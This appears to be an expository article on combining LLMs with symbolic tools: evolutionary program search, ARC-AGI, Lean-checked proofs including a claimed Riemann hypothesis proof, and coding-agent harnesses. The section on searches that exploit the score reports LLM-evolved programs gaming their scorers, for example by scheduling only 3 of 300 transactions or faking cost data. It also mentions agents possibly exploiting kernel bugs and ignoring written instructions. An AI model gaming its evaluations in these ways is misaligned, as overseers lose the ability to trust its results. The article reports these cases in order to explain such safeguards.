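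A* solved 61 of 210 tasks within three minutes each when it used programs written by Kimi K2.5, while the best standard method solved 75. The whole deficit came from the Miconic domain, where A* solved 4 tasks with the LLM's programs and the standard method solved 20. In the other six domains, A* with the LLM's programs solved 57 tasks and the standard method solved 55.

Seipp, who worked on four of these studies, told ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using an LLM as the planner is "still rarely the best choice", and recommended using it to build planners instead. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) make the same case, citing reliability and cost. The saving depends on having many tasks in the same domain. For a single task that an LLM can solve directly, writing and testing a heuristic may take more work than asking for a plan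 and checking it with VAL.

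## Searching over programs that an LLM proposes

When Corrêa and colleagues had an LLM write 25 planning heuristics and kept the best one, they ran a small program search. A program search needs a source of candidate programs, a way to score each candidate by running it, and a rule for choosing what to try next. Their rule was trivial, because every candidate came from the same prompt. Larger searches give good candidates back to the LLM to improve, sometimes over thousands or millions of attempts. Most of the checkers described so far only accept or reject, but a search works better with a graded score, which can show that one bad program is slightly better than another.

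### Breadth and depth

The simplest search tries every program, shortest first. If a language has 20 functions, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible programs that call five functions in a row. With 32 calls there are about 4 × 10⁴¹. The number of programs to try grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step and depth is the length of the program.

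*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reduced both numbers without an LLM. The system adds code fragments that recur in its solutions to its library as new functions, which makes later programs shorter. It also trains a small neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which functions the solution will probably use, and the search tries those first. Most domains had only 100 to 200 real tasks, so the network is also trained on tasks generated by running random programs built from the library.

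The learned functions in DreamCoder's library let it sort a list in five calls, compared with 32 in the original language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take more than 10⁷² years. On 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", the system solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes allowed for each problem. Removing either the network or the library learning lowered the results.

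An LLM reduces the breadth much further because it has learned from a vast amount of human code what sensible programs look like. It can also write in an ordinary programming language, so nobody has to design a special one for the search.

### FunSearch

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used an LLM to search for large cap sets. A cap set in n dimensions is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. In two dimensions there are nine possible points, and the largest cap set has four. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 possible points and far too many collections to try.

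Their system, FunSearch, searches for a program that builds the set. The researchers wrote a fixed skeleton that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The LLM writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The skeleton can produce only valid cap sets, whatever the LLM writes, and each program's score is the size of its set.

In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier functions from its store, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them in the prompt in order of score, labelled versions 0 and 1, followed by an empty version 2 for the LLM to complete. It then runs the new function, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. To stop variants of one early success from filling the store, FunSearch divides it into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours, it clears the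 worse half of the islands and restarts each cleared island with the best function from a surviving island.

After about a million LLM samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found one that large. FunSearch also produced rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated loads of 100,000 items, the best rule used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule.

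People can learn from the result because it is a program. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that one of the evolved functions treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions and got a better result than the unrestricted search.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) scaled up the same loop. FunSearch evolves one function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language. Its prompts contain earlier programs, their scores and background material, and the LLM replies with edits to the current program. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies most of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones. Candidates first take tests that need little compute, and only the promising ones go on to tests that need more. AlphaEvolve needs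 thousands of LLM samples instead of a million.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needs 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. At Google, it sped up a matrix-multiplication program used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%.

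Novikov and colleagues then removed components one at a time on two problems, matrix multiplication and the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size. To test evolution, they gave the LLM the same initial program every time instead of the improved ones. In other tests, they took the background out of the prompt or used only a small LLM. Each change made the results clearly worse. In FunSearch, by contrast, the choice of LLM made little difference, perhaps because FunSearch asked for only a few lines of code.

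Nobody can remove the evaluator in the same way, because nothing else in the search distinguishes good programs from bad ones. The evidence for evolution also comes from only two problems, with three runs of each setting. An LLM that keeps receiving a poor initial program may do worse than one that starts from scratch.

### Does evolution beat plain sampling?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asks the LLM for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other works in batches and shows the LLM a random selection of earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

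Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and batch sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily change. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, the three methods reached 402 to 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert help.

How people formulated the problem often mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them. Gideoni and colleagues note that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*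 (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, also found that the search's success could depend on a good formulation.

A dollar budget is fairer than the usual practice of allowing each method the same number of programs, because evolutionary prompts include earlier programs and are therefore longer. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems with GPT-5 mini and found that an evolved program takes about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. The table shows how much better the evolutionary systems scored than independent sampling with the same number of tokens.

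| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle is as large as possible) | +27% | +28% | +23% |
| Packing circles in a square | +1% | +4% | +4% |
| Planning data broadcasts | −1% | +5% | +5% |
| Scheduling transactions | +2% | +4% | +2% |
| Scheduling LLM requests | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The advantage depends much more on the task than on the system. Gideoni and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On the Heilbronn problem, independent sampling reached 0.0334 and batch sampling reached 0.0365. Batch sampling ignores scores when it picks earlier programs, so this gain seems to come from building on earlier programs, not from selecting the best ones.

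Oved and colleagues call most of evolution's advantage over sampling an accounting artefact, which is somewhat overstated. Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs lowered the average advantage only from 9% to 7%. Excluding programs that cheated the score made a far bigger difference. These margins may be underestimates, because sampling had nearly stopped improving at the largest budget while evolution was still rising. A 4% advantage is not small in circle packing, where AlphaEvolve's record exceeded the old one by 0.07%.

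Two studies that favour evolution counted programs or evaluations instead of tokens. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved control programs for mobile networks. Evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system at packing 26 circles. The baseline may still have used fewer tokens if its prompts were as short as those for independent samples.

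Comparing systems at a single budget can also mislead. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved's group found a task on which the system that looked worst with one run was the best with forty. An LLM may also be the wrong tool for the later stages of a search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took one program from partway through a run on a mathematical problem and tuned its numerical settings with a conventional optimiser. This often matched or beat the run's final result.

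Neither Gideoni's group nor Oved's gave the same budget to a single modern coding agent that decides what to run and revise. Many developers would consider such an agent the obvious alternative.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Neural, symbolic and mixed systems compete directly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule. Here is a much easier puzzle of the same kind, with numbers for colours and 0 for the background:

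```
example 1            example 2            test
2 0 0     2 2 2      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 6 0  →  6 6 6      0 0 4  →  ?
0 0 3     3 3 3      0 0 0     0 0 0      5 0 0
```

Each coloured cell fills its row, so the answer has a row of 0s, a row of 4s and a row of 5s. A program search runs every candidate on the examples. "Copy the first cell across each row" fails because it leaves the bottom row of the first example empty. "If the top-left cell is 2, print the first answer, otherwise print the second" passes both examples but gets the test wrong. A few examples can't rule out such programs, so the search must also favour short, general ones.

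AlexNot, which has no neural network, looks for the programs that best compress the examples. It uses an evolutionary search guided by pattern-matchers for basic concepts. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports that AlexNot needs 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition. The table groups scores on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the puzzles, by test set.

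| Test set | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation set | AlexNot | 13.33% |
| Competition leaderboard | AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% |
| Competition leaderboard | LLM agents that write and test programs (Frieder) | 87.22% |
| Private set | Winner in 2025 | 24.03% |
| Private set | Winner in 2026 | 91.25% |

Case and Danger describe 13.33% as comparable to the top three private scores of 2025, but developers can study only the public puzzles. The 31.53% and 24.03% scores also come from different sets, so the difference between them doesn't measure what AlexNot added to NVARC. AlexNot is still impressive for its cost, and it shows that search without training on human text can solve some of these puzzles.

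The two leaderboard scores are more comparable, and the gap between them is very large. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that is also a mixed system. It runs several agents based on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each agent writes programs that transform the grids and tests them in its own workspace, and another step reviews and revises the answers. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices, so we can't tell from the score how much running the programs contributed. The entry also needed four graphics processors for up to twelve hours.

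*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private set in 2026. The newer ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player must discover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test setup. AlexNot has only a design sketch for playing these games and no score to compare.

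### Searches that exploit the score

A program that memorises two ARC examples is harmless, but a long search can find similar tricks in practical tasks. In Oved and colleagues' scheduling task, the best program scored five times as high as independent sampling by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. Because the search selected programs with high scores, it kept the trick and built on it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. Once the researchers required all 300 transactions, the fivefold advantage shrank to 2%.

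Another flaw, which was harder to catch, was in the simulator for data broadcasts. It calculated costs from network data that the candidate program supplied, so a program could make its plan look cheaper than it was. Running the program again gave the same false cost, and the researchers found the problem only by comparing the program's network with the real one. The scorers for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem did not have this flaw because they checked the finished arrangement directly.

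Even a score that measures the right thing can be noisy. If 50 programs are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the one with the highest score will, on average, look nearly 7 points better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they searched for programs that call an LLM several times to answer competition mathematics questions. The selected programs scored more than 10 points lower on new questions, and all of them did worse than a majority vote. Retesting the most promising candidates on more questions largely solved the problem.

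These requirements exclude many tasks. Romera-Paredes and colleagues recommend FunSearch only where a program can score candidates quickly and measure small improvements. They considered theorem proving unsuitable because it was unclear how to grade an unfinished proof. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments.

Google's use of AlphaEvolve in its data centres shows the precautions needed when a score is only approximate. The search used a simulator to improve a rule for assigning jobs to machines. Engineers tested the rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then measured it again after deployment, when it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They also limited the damage a bad rule could do by having it rank only machines that the existing scheduler had already found able to run the job.

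## Mathematical proof: from geometry engines to Lean

A program can reliably check a finished proof, which makes mathematics the most favourable field for pairing an LLM with a symbolic checker. Theorem proving is a poor fit for a search like FunSearch, though, because unfinished proofs are hard to score. The main systems have relied on the symbolic part for different jobs, which include helping to find a proof, checking it, and persuading people who can't follow it.

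### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, largely because of Mathlib, its library of mathematics that has already been checked. Here is a complete Lean proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
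  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The top line is the claim that, for any statements p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The bottom line is the proof. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, so h consists of h.1, which proves p, and h.2, which proves q. The angle brackets join the two in the opposite order.

Lean treats a statement as a type and its proofs as values of that type, so it checks a proof the way a compiler checks types. For example, if h is a proof of p ∧ q ("p and q"), then ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ is a proof of q ∧ p. If someone wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, Lean would find a proof of p where it needs a proof of q and report an error.

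People seldom write long proofs out in this much detail. They use tactics, which are small programs that fill in the steps, or they ask an LLM. Both can make mistakes, but this doesn't matter much, because Lean passes whatever they produce to its kernel, a small program that implements only the basic rules of the logic. The kernel has to accept a proof before the theorem counts as proved, so a user has to trust a few thousand lines of code instead of everything that helped write the proof.

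Even a small kernel can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two August 2026 reports on kernel faults. De Moura, who created Lean, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding such vulnerabilities. The usual precaution is to export the proof and run it through other checkers too, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

Lean now includes a stronger safeguard, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that anything it accepts has a model in set theory, and so can't be contradictory unless set theory is. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche's code into a running program, so Breitner also used AI to translate the checker into a Rust version called con-ron. Some people worried that AI agents would exploit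 kernel bugs instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports having seen no agent try this without being told to.

### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry relied on its symbolic engine to find proofs as well as to check them. Trinh, Wu and colleagues described it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). The engine starts from the facts given in a problem and applies rules to derive new ones until it reaches the goal or can derive nothing more. An algebraic component handles sums of angles and ratios of lengths.

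The engine gets stuck when a proof needs a point that isn't in the diagram. Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the engine has to show that the angles at B and C are equal using only rules about congruent triangles. The diagram has only one triangle, so the engine has nothing to compare it with. If someone adds D, the midpoint of BC, then triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. There are infinitely many points one could add, and no rule determines which will help. In AlphaGeometry, a small language model suggests a point, the engine derives everything it can from the larger diagram, and the two steps repeat.

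The engine also produced the training data. It drew random diagrams, derived whatever followed, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced about 100 million proofs, none of them written by people, and 9 million had added points.

Trinh and colleagues tested parts of the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They estimated that the average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of them.

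| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction rules only | 7 |
| Full engine, with algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with added points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Adding the trained network solved 11 more problems, while adding GPT-4 solved one more. But later work found that symbolic methods could do much more than this comparison suggested. Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns a diagram into polynomial equations and mechanically tests whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 problems, but Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that it solved 15, with at most five minutes for each on a laptop. Combined with AlphaGeometry's engine, but not its network, it solved 21. In 2025, Duan, Liang and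 colleagues reported solving 28 without a network, using better hand-written rules for choosing points.

So the network was not necessary, at least for these 30 problems. The rules that replaced it were written later, when everyone could study the benchmark, so they may fit the benchmark unusually well. The network learned to choose points without anyone having to work out the rules, which is much the same trade-off that Sutton describes in "The Bitter Lesson". Wu's method also produces pages of algebra that few geometers would find enlightening, whereas AlphaGeometry's proofs use steps a student could follow.

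### AlphaProof

Geometry suits an engine like this because a short list of rules covers most of it. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works in Lean, which can express nearly any mathematics. Lean has no comparable engine that derives everything of interest, so the network has to suggest every step.

Lean shows what remains to be proved, and the network proposes tactics and estimates how much work each would leave. Lean runs a tactic and either rejects it or returns the new goals. A search like AlphaGo's chooses which branch to explore next. If a tactic splits a goal into two cases, the system has to prove both. Lean also helps find the proof by rejecting invalid steps immediately and keeping an exact record of what is left.

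AlphaProof also learned by reinforcement learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. Its developers had a language model translate about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many of these translations were wrong, but that did little harm in training because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the system can practise proving or disproving.

People translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into formal language by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed up to three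 days for a problem. For hard problems, it first generated many variants and trained on them.

### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

A year later, formal search no longer looked essential. At the 2025 Olympiad, a version of Google's Gemini with its Deep Think mode and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, with no translation into Lean and no program checking the steps.

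Systems that used Lean did about as well. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five problems, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four during the contest and a fifth afterwards. The results show that a strong enough LLM can find proofs at this level without formal search, but they don't show that formal search is useless.

People had to do the checking instead. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Checking by hand is practical for six problems with known solutions of a few pages each, but much less so for research papers that a model can write faster than experts can read.

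### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

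None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, puts the share of papers that did at around 45%. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, but the withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the other papers. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and a single mistake placed at random would have landed in a paper without Lean code more than half the time.

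A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered every main theorem. It published the code alongside the papers, and some of it was probably unfinished.

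The statement itself can also be wrong. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a statement. Nobody could prove it, which would eventually reveal the mistake. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can define a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it without proving anything about the Riemann hypothesis.

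An expert can spot the missing condition in Fermat's theorem at a glance, but other statements are harder to check because they depend on a long chain of definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, since leaving a group off the list or defining one wrongly would normally make the theorem false. But it reverses the usual order, in which the value of a proof depends on the statement being right.

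### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 150 years. It concerns the zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum converges and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. The places where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In Mathlib, the hypothesis amounts to this:

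if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The negative even numbers were already known to be zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definition explicitly excludes that point. This statement is unusually easy to verify because it fits on one line, it was in Mathlib before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it.

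The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no conventional paper. Alpöge said that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). No referee could have read that much, but several programs had accepted the proof by the same evening.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks as they finished. All the files compiled, and the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, so no step had been left out. A checker called nanoda, written independently of Lean's kernel, accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads. A third outside checker, lean4lean, accepted all but five files at its normal settings,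 and accepted those five after Sutherland raised its step limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof.

A proof can be valid and still prove the wrong theorem, as some of OpenAI's Lean code shows. Volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two programs compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved and found them identical. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and more checkers, including con-ron, had accepted it. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered with them.

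Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks. But the verdict doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, because Lean's kernel and nanoda are both older than con-leche, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

Lean's role in finding the proof is less clear. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. He says that he and Claude "also" produced the Lean version. Writing 17 million lines that compile requires constant feedback from Lean, and that feedback may well have exposed gaps in the argument, but the ideas seem to have come from ordinary mathematical reasoning.

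Lean's role in persuading people is much clearer. Alpöge's outline made no sense to experts in the field. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a different proof by Alessandro Masullo, written by a person in the normal way. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, and Masullo says it is far from ready. People accepted the Lean proof almost at once, although no human could read it, because they didn't have to judge the argument themselves.

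### What the proof means

A checker can establish that a theorem is true without showing why. People have begun to work that out. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into a hard estimate and two more familiar steps. The estimate limits the size of certain weighted sums over the primes. For any small ε, there are such sums that stay below x^(½ + 9ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y. These limits rule out zeros of the zeta function with real part above ½, and the function's symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below ½.

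Most of the difficulty is in the estimate. Within two days of the announcement, Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, drafted a 265-page explanation with the help of three AI systems. The draft derives the hypothesis from thirteen simpler claims, but it doesn't fully prove any of them and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

The formal proof makes one part of this work easier because people can simplify it without first understanding all of it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, other colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorem statements were unchanged and that six kernels, which would have rejected the new proof if the cuts had broken the argument, accepted it within five hours. A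 longer edition of 300,000 lines is meant for people to read.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, and that these AI results don't qualify. Mathematicians do want to know more than whether a result is true, and a proof that explains its result often helps to solve other problems. But this is an objection to calling the Lean code a proof, and it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Anyone whose work had assumed the hypothesis can now rely on it. People can also understand some AI proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement.

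Mathematicians can also use the same tools to catch slips in arguments they fully understand. Taylor checks his own papers in Lean with the help of a frontier model and has published instructions for others.

Formal mathematics could still grow faster than people can maintain it. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, which the outside checkers can't yet handle. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Wrong definitions are one way this could happen. A kernel will catch a false step in a proof, but it can't check whether a definition describes the object mathematicians had in mind, and every later theorem that uses a wrong definition inherits the mistake.

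## Whole agents: what the surrounding program contributes

Lean does one job in a mathematical system, so its contribution is fairly easy to identify. A coding agent such as Claude Code surrounds its model with many symbolic parts, and people disagree about how much those parts contribute to the agent's success.

### The parts of a coding agent

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for coding, and found much the same parts in each. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that prints dates in the wrong order. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model calls the search tool to find "format_date" in the project. The harness checks that its permission rules allow the search, runs it and returns the result. The model then calls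 a tool to edit a file and, a turn later, another to run the tests. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

In Claude Code, users can add a "stop hook", such as a rule that the agent may not finish while a test is failing. If a test is failing, the harness adds the error message to the conversation and the model continues.

| Part | What it does | Symbolic or neural |
|---|---|---|
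| Model | Reads the conversation and chooses the next step | Neural |
| Loop | Calls the model, carries out its requests and decides when to stop | Symbolic |
| Tools | Search, edit, compile and run code | Mostly symbolic, though a tool can start another LLM |
| Permission rules | Allow a request, refuse it or ask the user | Symbolic, though OpenAI's Codex can also have an LLM review requests |
| Context management | Shortens the conversation when it gets too long | Both: rules delete old tool results, and an LLM writes summaries |
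| Tests | Accept or reject the finished code | Symbolic, though an LLM may have written them |

The difference matters most when something must never happen. A developer can write "never delete the database" in a project file, which becomes part of the model's prompt, but the model may still issue a command to delete it. A permission rule makes the harness block the command. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls the written instruction a preference and the permission rule a control. A sandbox, which the operating system enforces, can also stop a harmful command that the rules don't cover.

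Harnesses vary widely in size. Claude Code has 43 tools and a large codebase. The research agent mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of Python and one tool, the command line, which the model can still use to run compilers and tests.

### Marcus and the leaked source code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. A routine update had included an internal debugging file, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak proved the agent was neuro-symbolic. His main evidence was the file print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" that does pattern matching. He wrote that it was largely a big if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, and that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once. He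 concluded that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling.

Other accounts support his numbers but not his description. Vaughan's *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives the same nesting and branch counts. So does the article Marcus links to, Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, but it presents the file as an example of bad engineering. It cites a reader's list of what the 3,167-line function contains: the agent's run loop, rate limits, login to Amazon's cloud, plugin loading, keyboard interrupts and model switching. Most of this is housekeeping. The pattern matching that readers discussed most is in a different file and searches users' messages for swear words to detect frustration.

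bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) locates the heart of the agent in another file again, query.ts, which holds a loop of 1,729 lines. Some of the rules there are quite clever. If the model's reply is cut off, the harness first raises the length limit from about 8,000 tokens to 64,000, then asks the model up to three times to continue. It also stops an agent that has been told to continue at least three times and is adding fewer than 500 tokens at a time. These rules keep the agent running sensibly, but the model still has to work out where the bug is and how to fix it.

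(None of these accounts is fully reliable. Tech Trenches gives QueryEngine.ts 46,000 lines and bits-bytes-nn gives it 1,295. The larger figure is probably a count of bytes, since it and two similar ones add up to more than Tech Trenches' total for the core code.)

A common reply to Marcus is that all software around a model consists of explicit rules, even the password check on a chatbot's login page. By this standard, every LLM product has been neuro-symbolic from the start, as Kautz's broadest class already implies, so being neuro-symbolic can't be why Claude Code is better than its predecessors. Marcus has a stronger case when he counts code execution as symbolic AI, but the 100-line agent can execute code too.

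Reading source code can't show whether the harness or the model caused an improvement. To find out, someone has to change each one while keeping the other fixed.

### Changing the harness and changing the model

The most careful comparison is *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source product OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han repeated most of the runs unchanged, because the same agent often solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. The table shows the number of tasks solved in each run.

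| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

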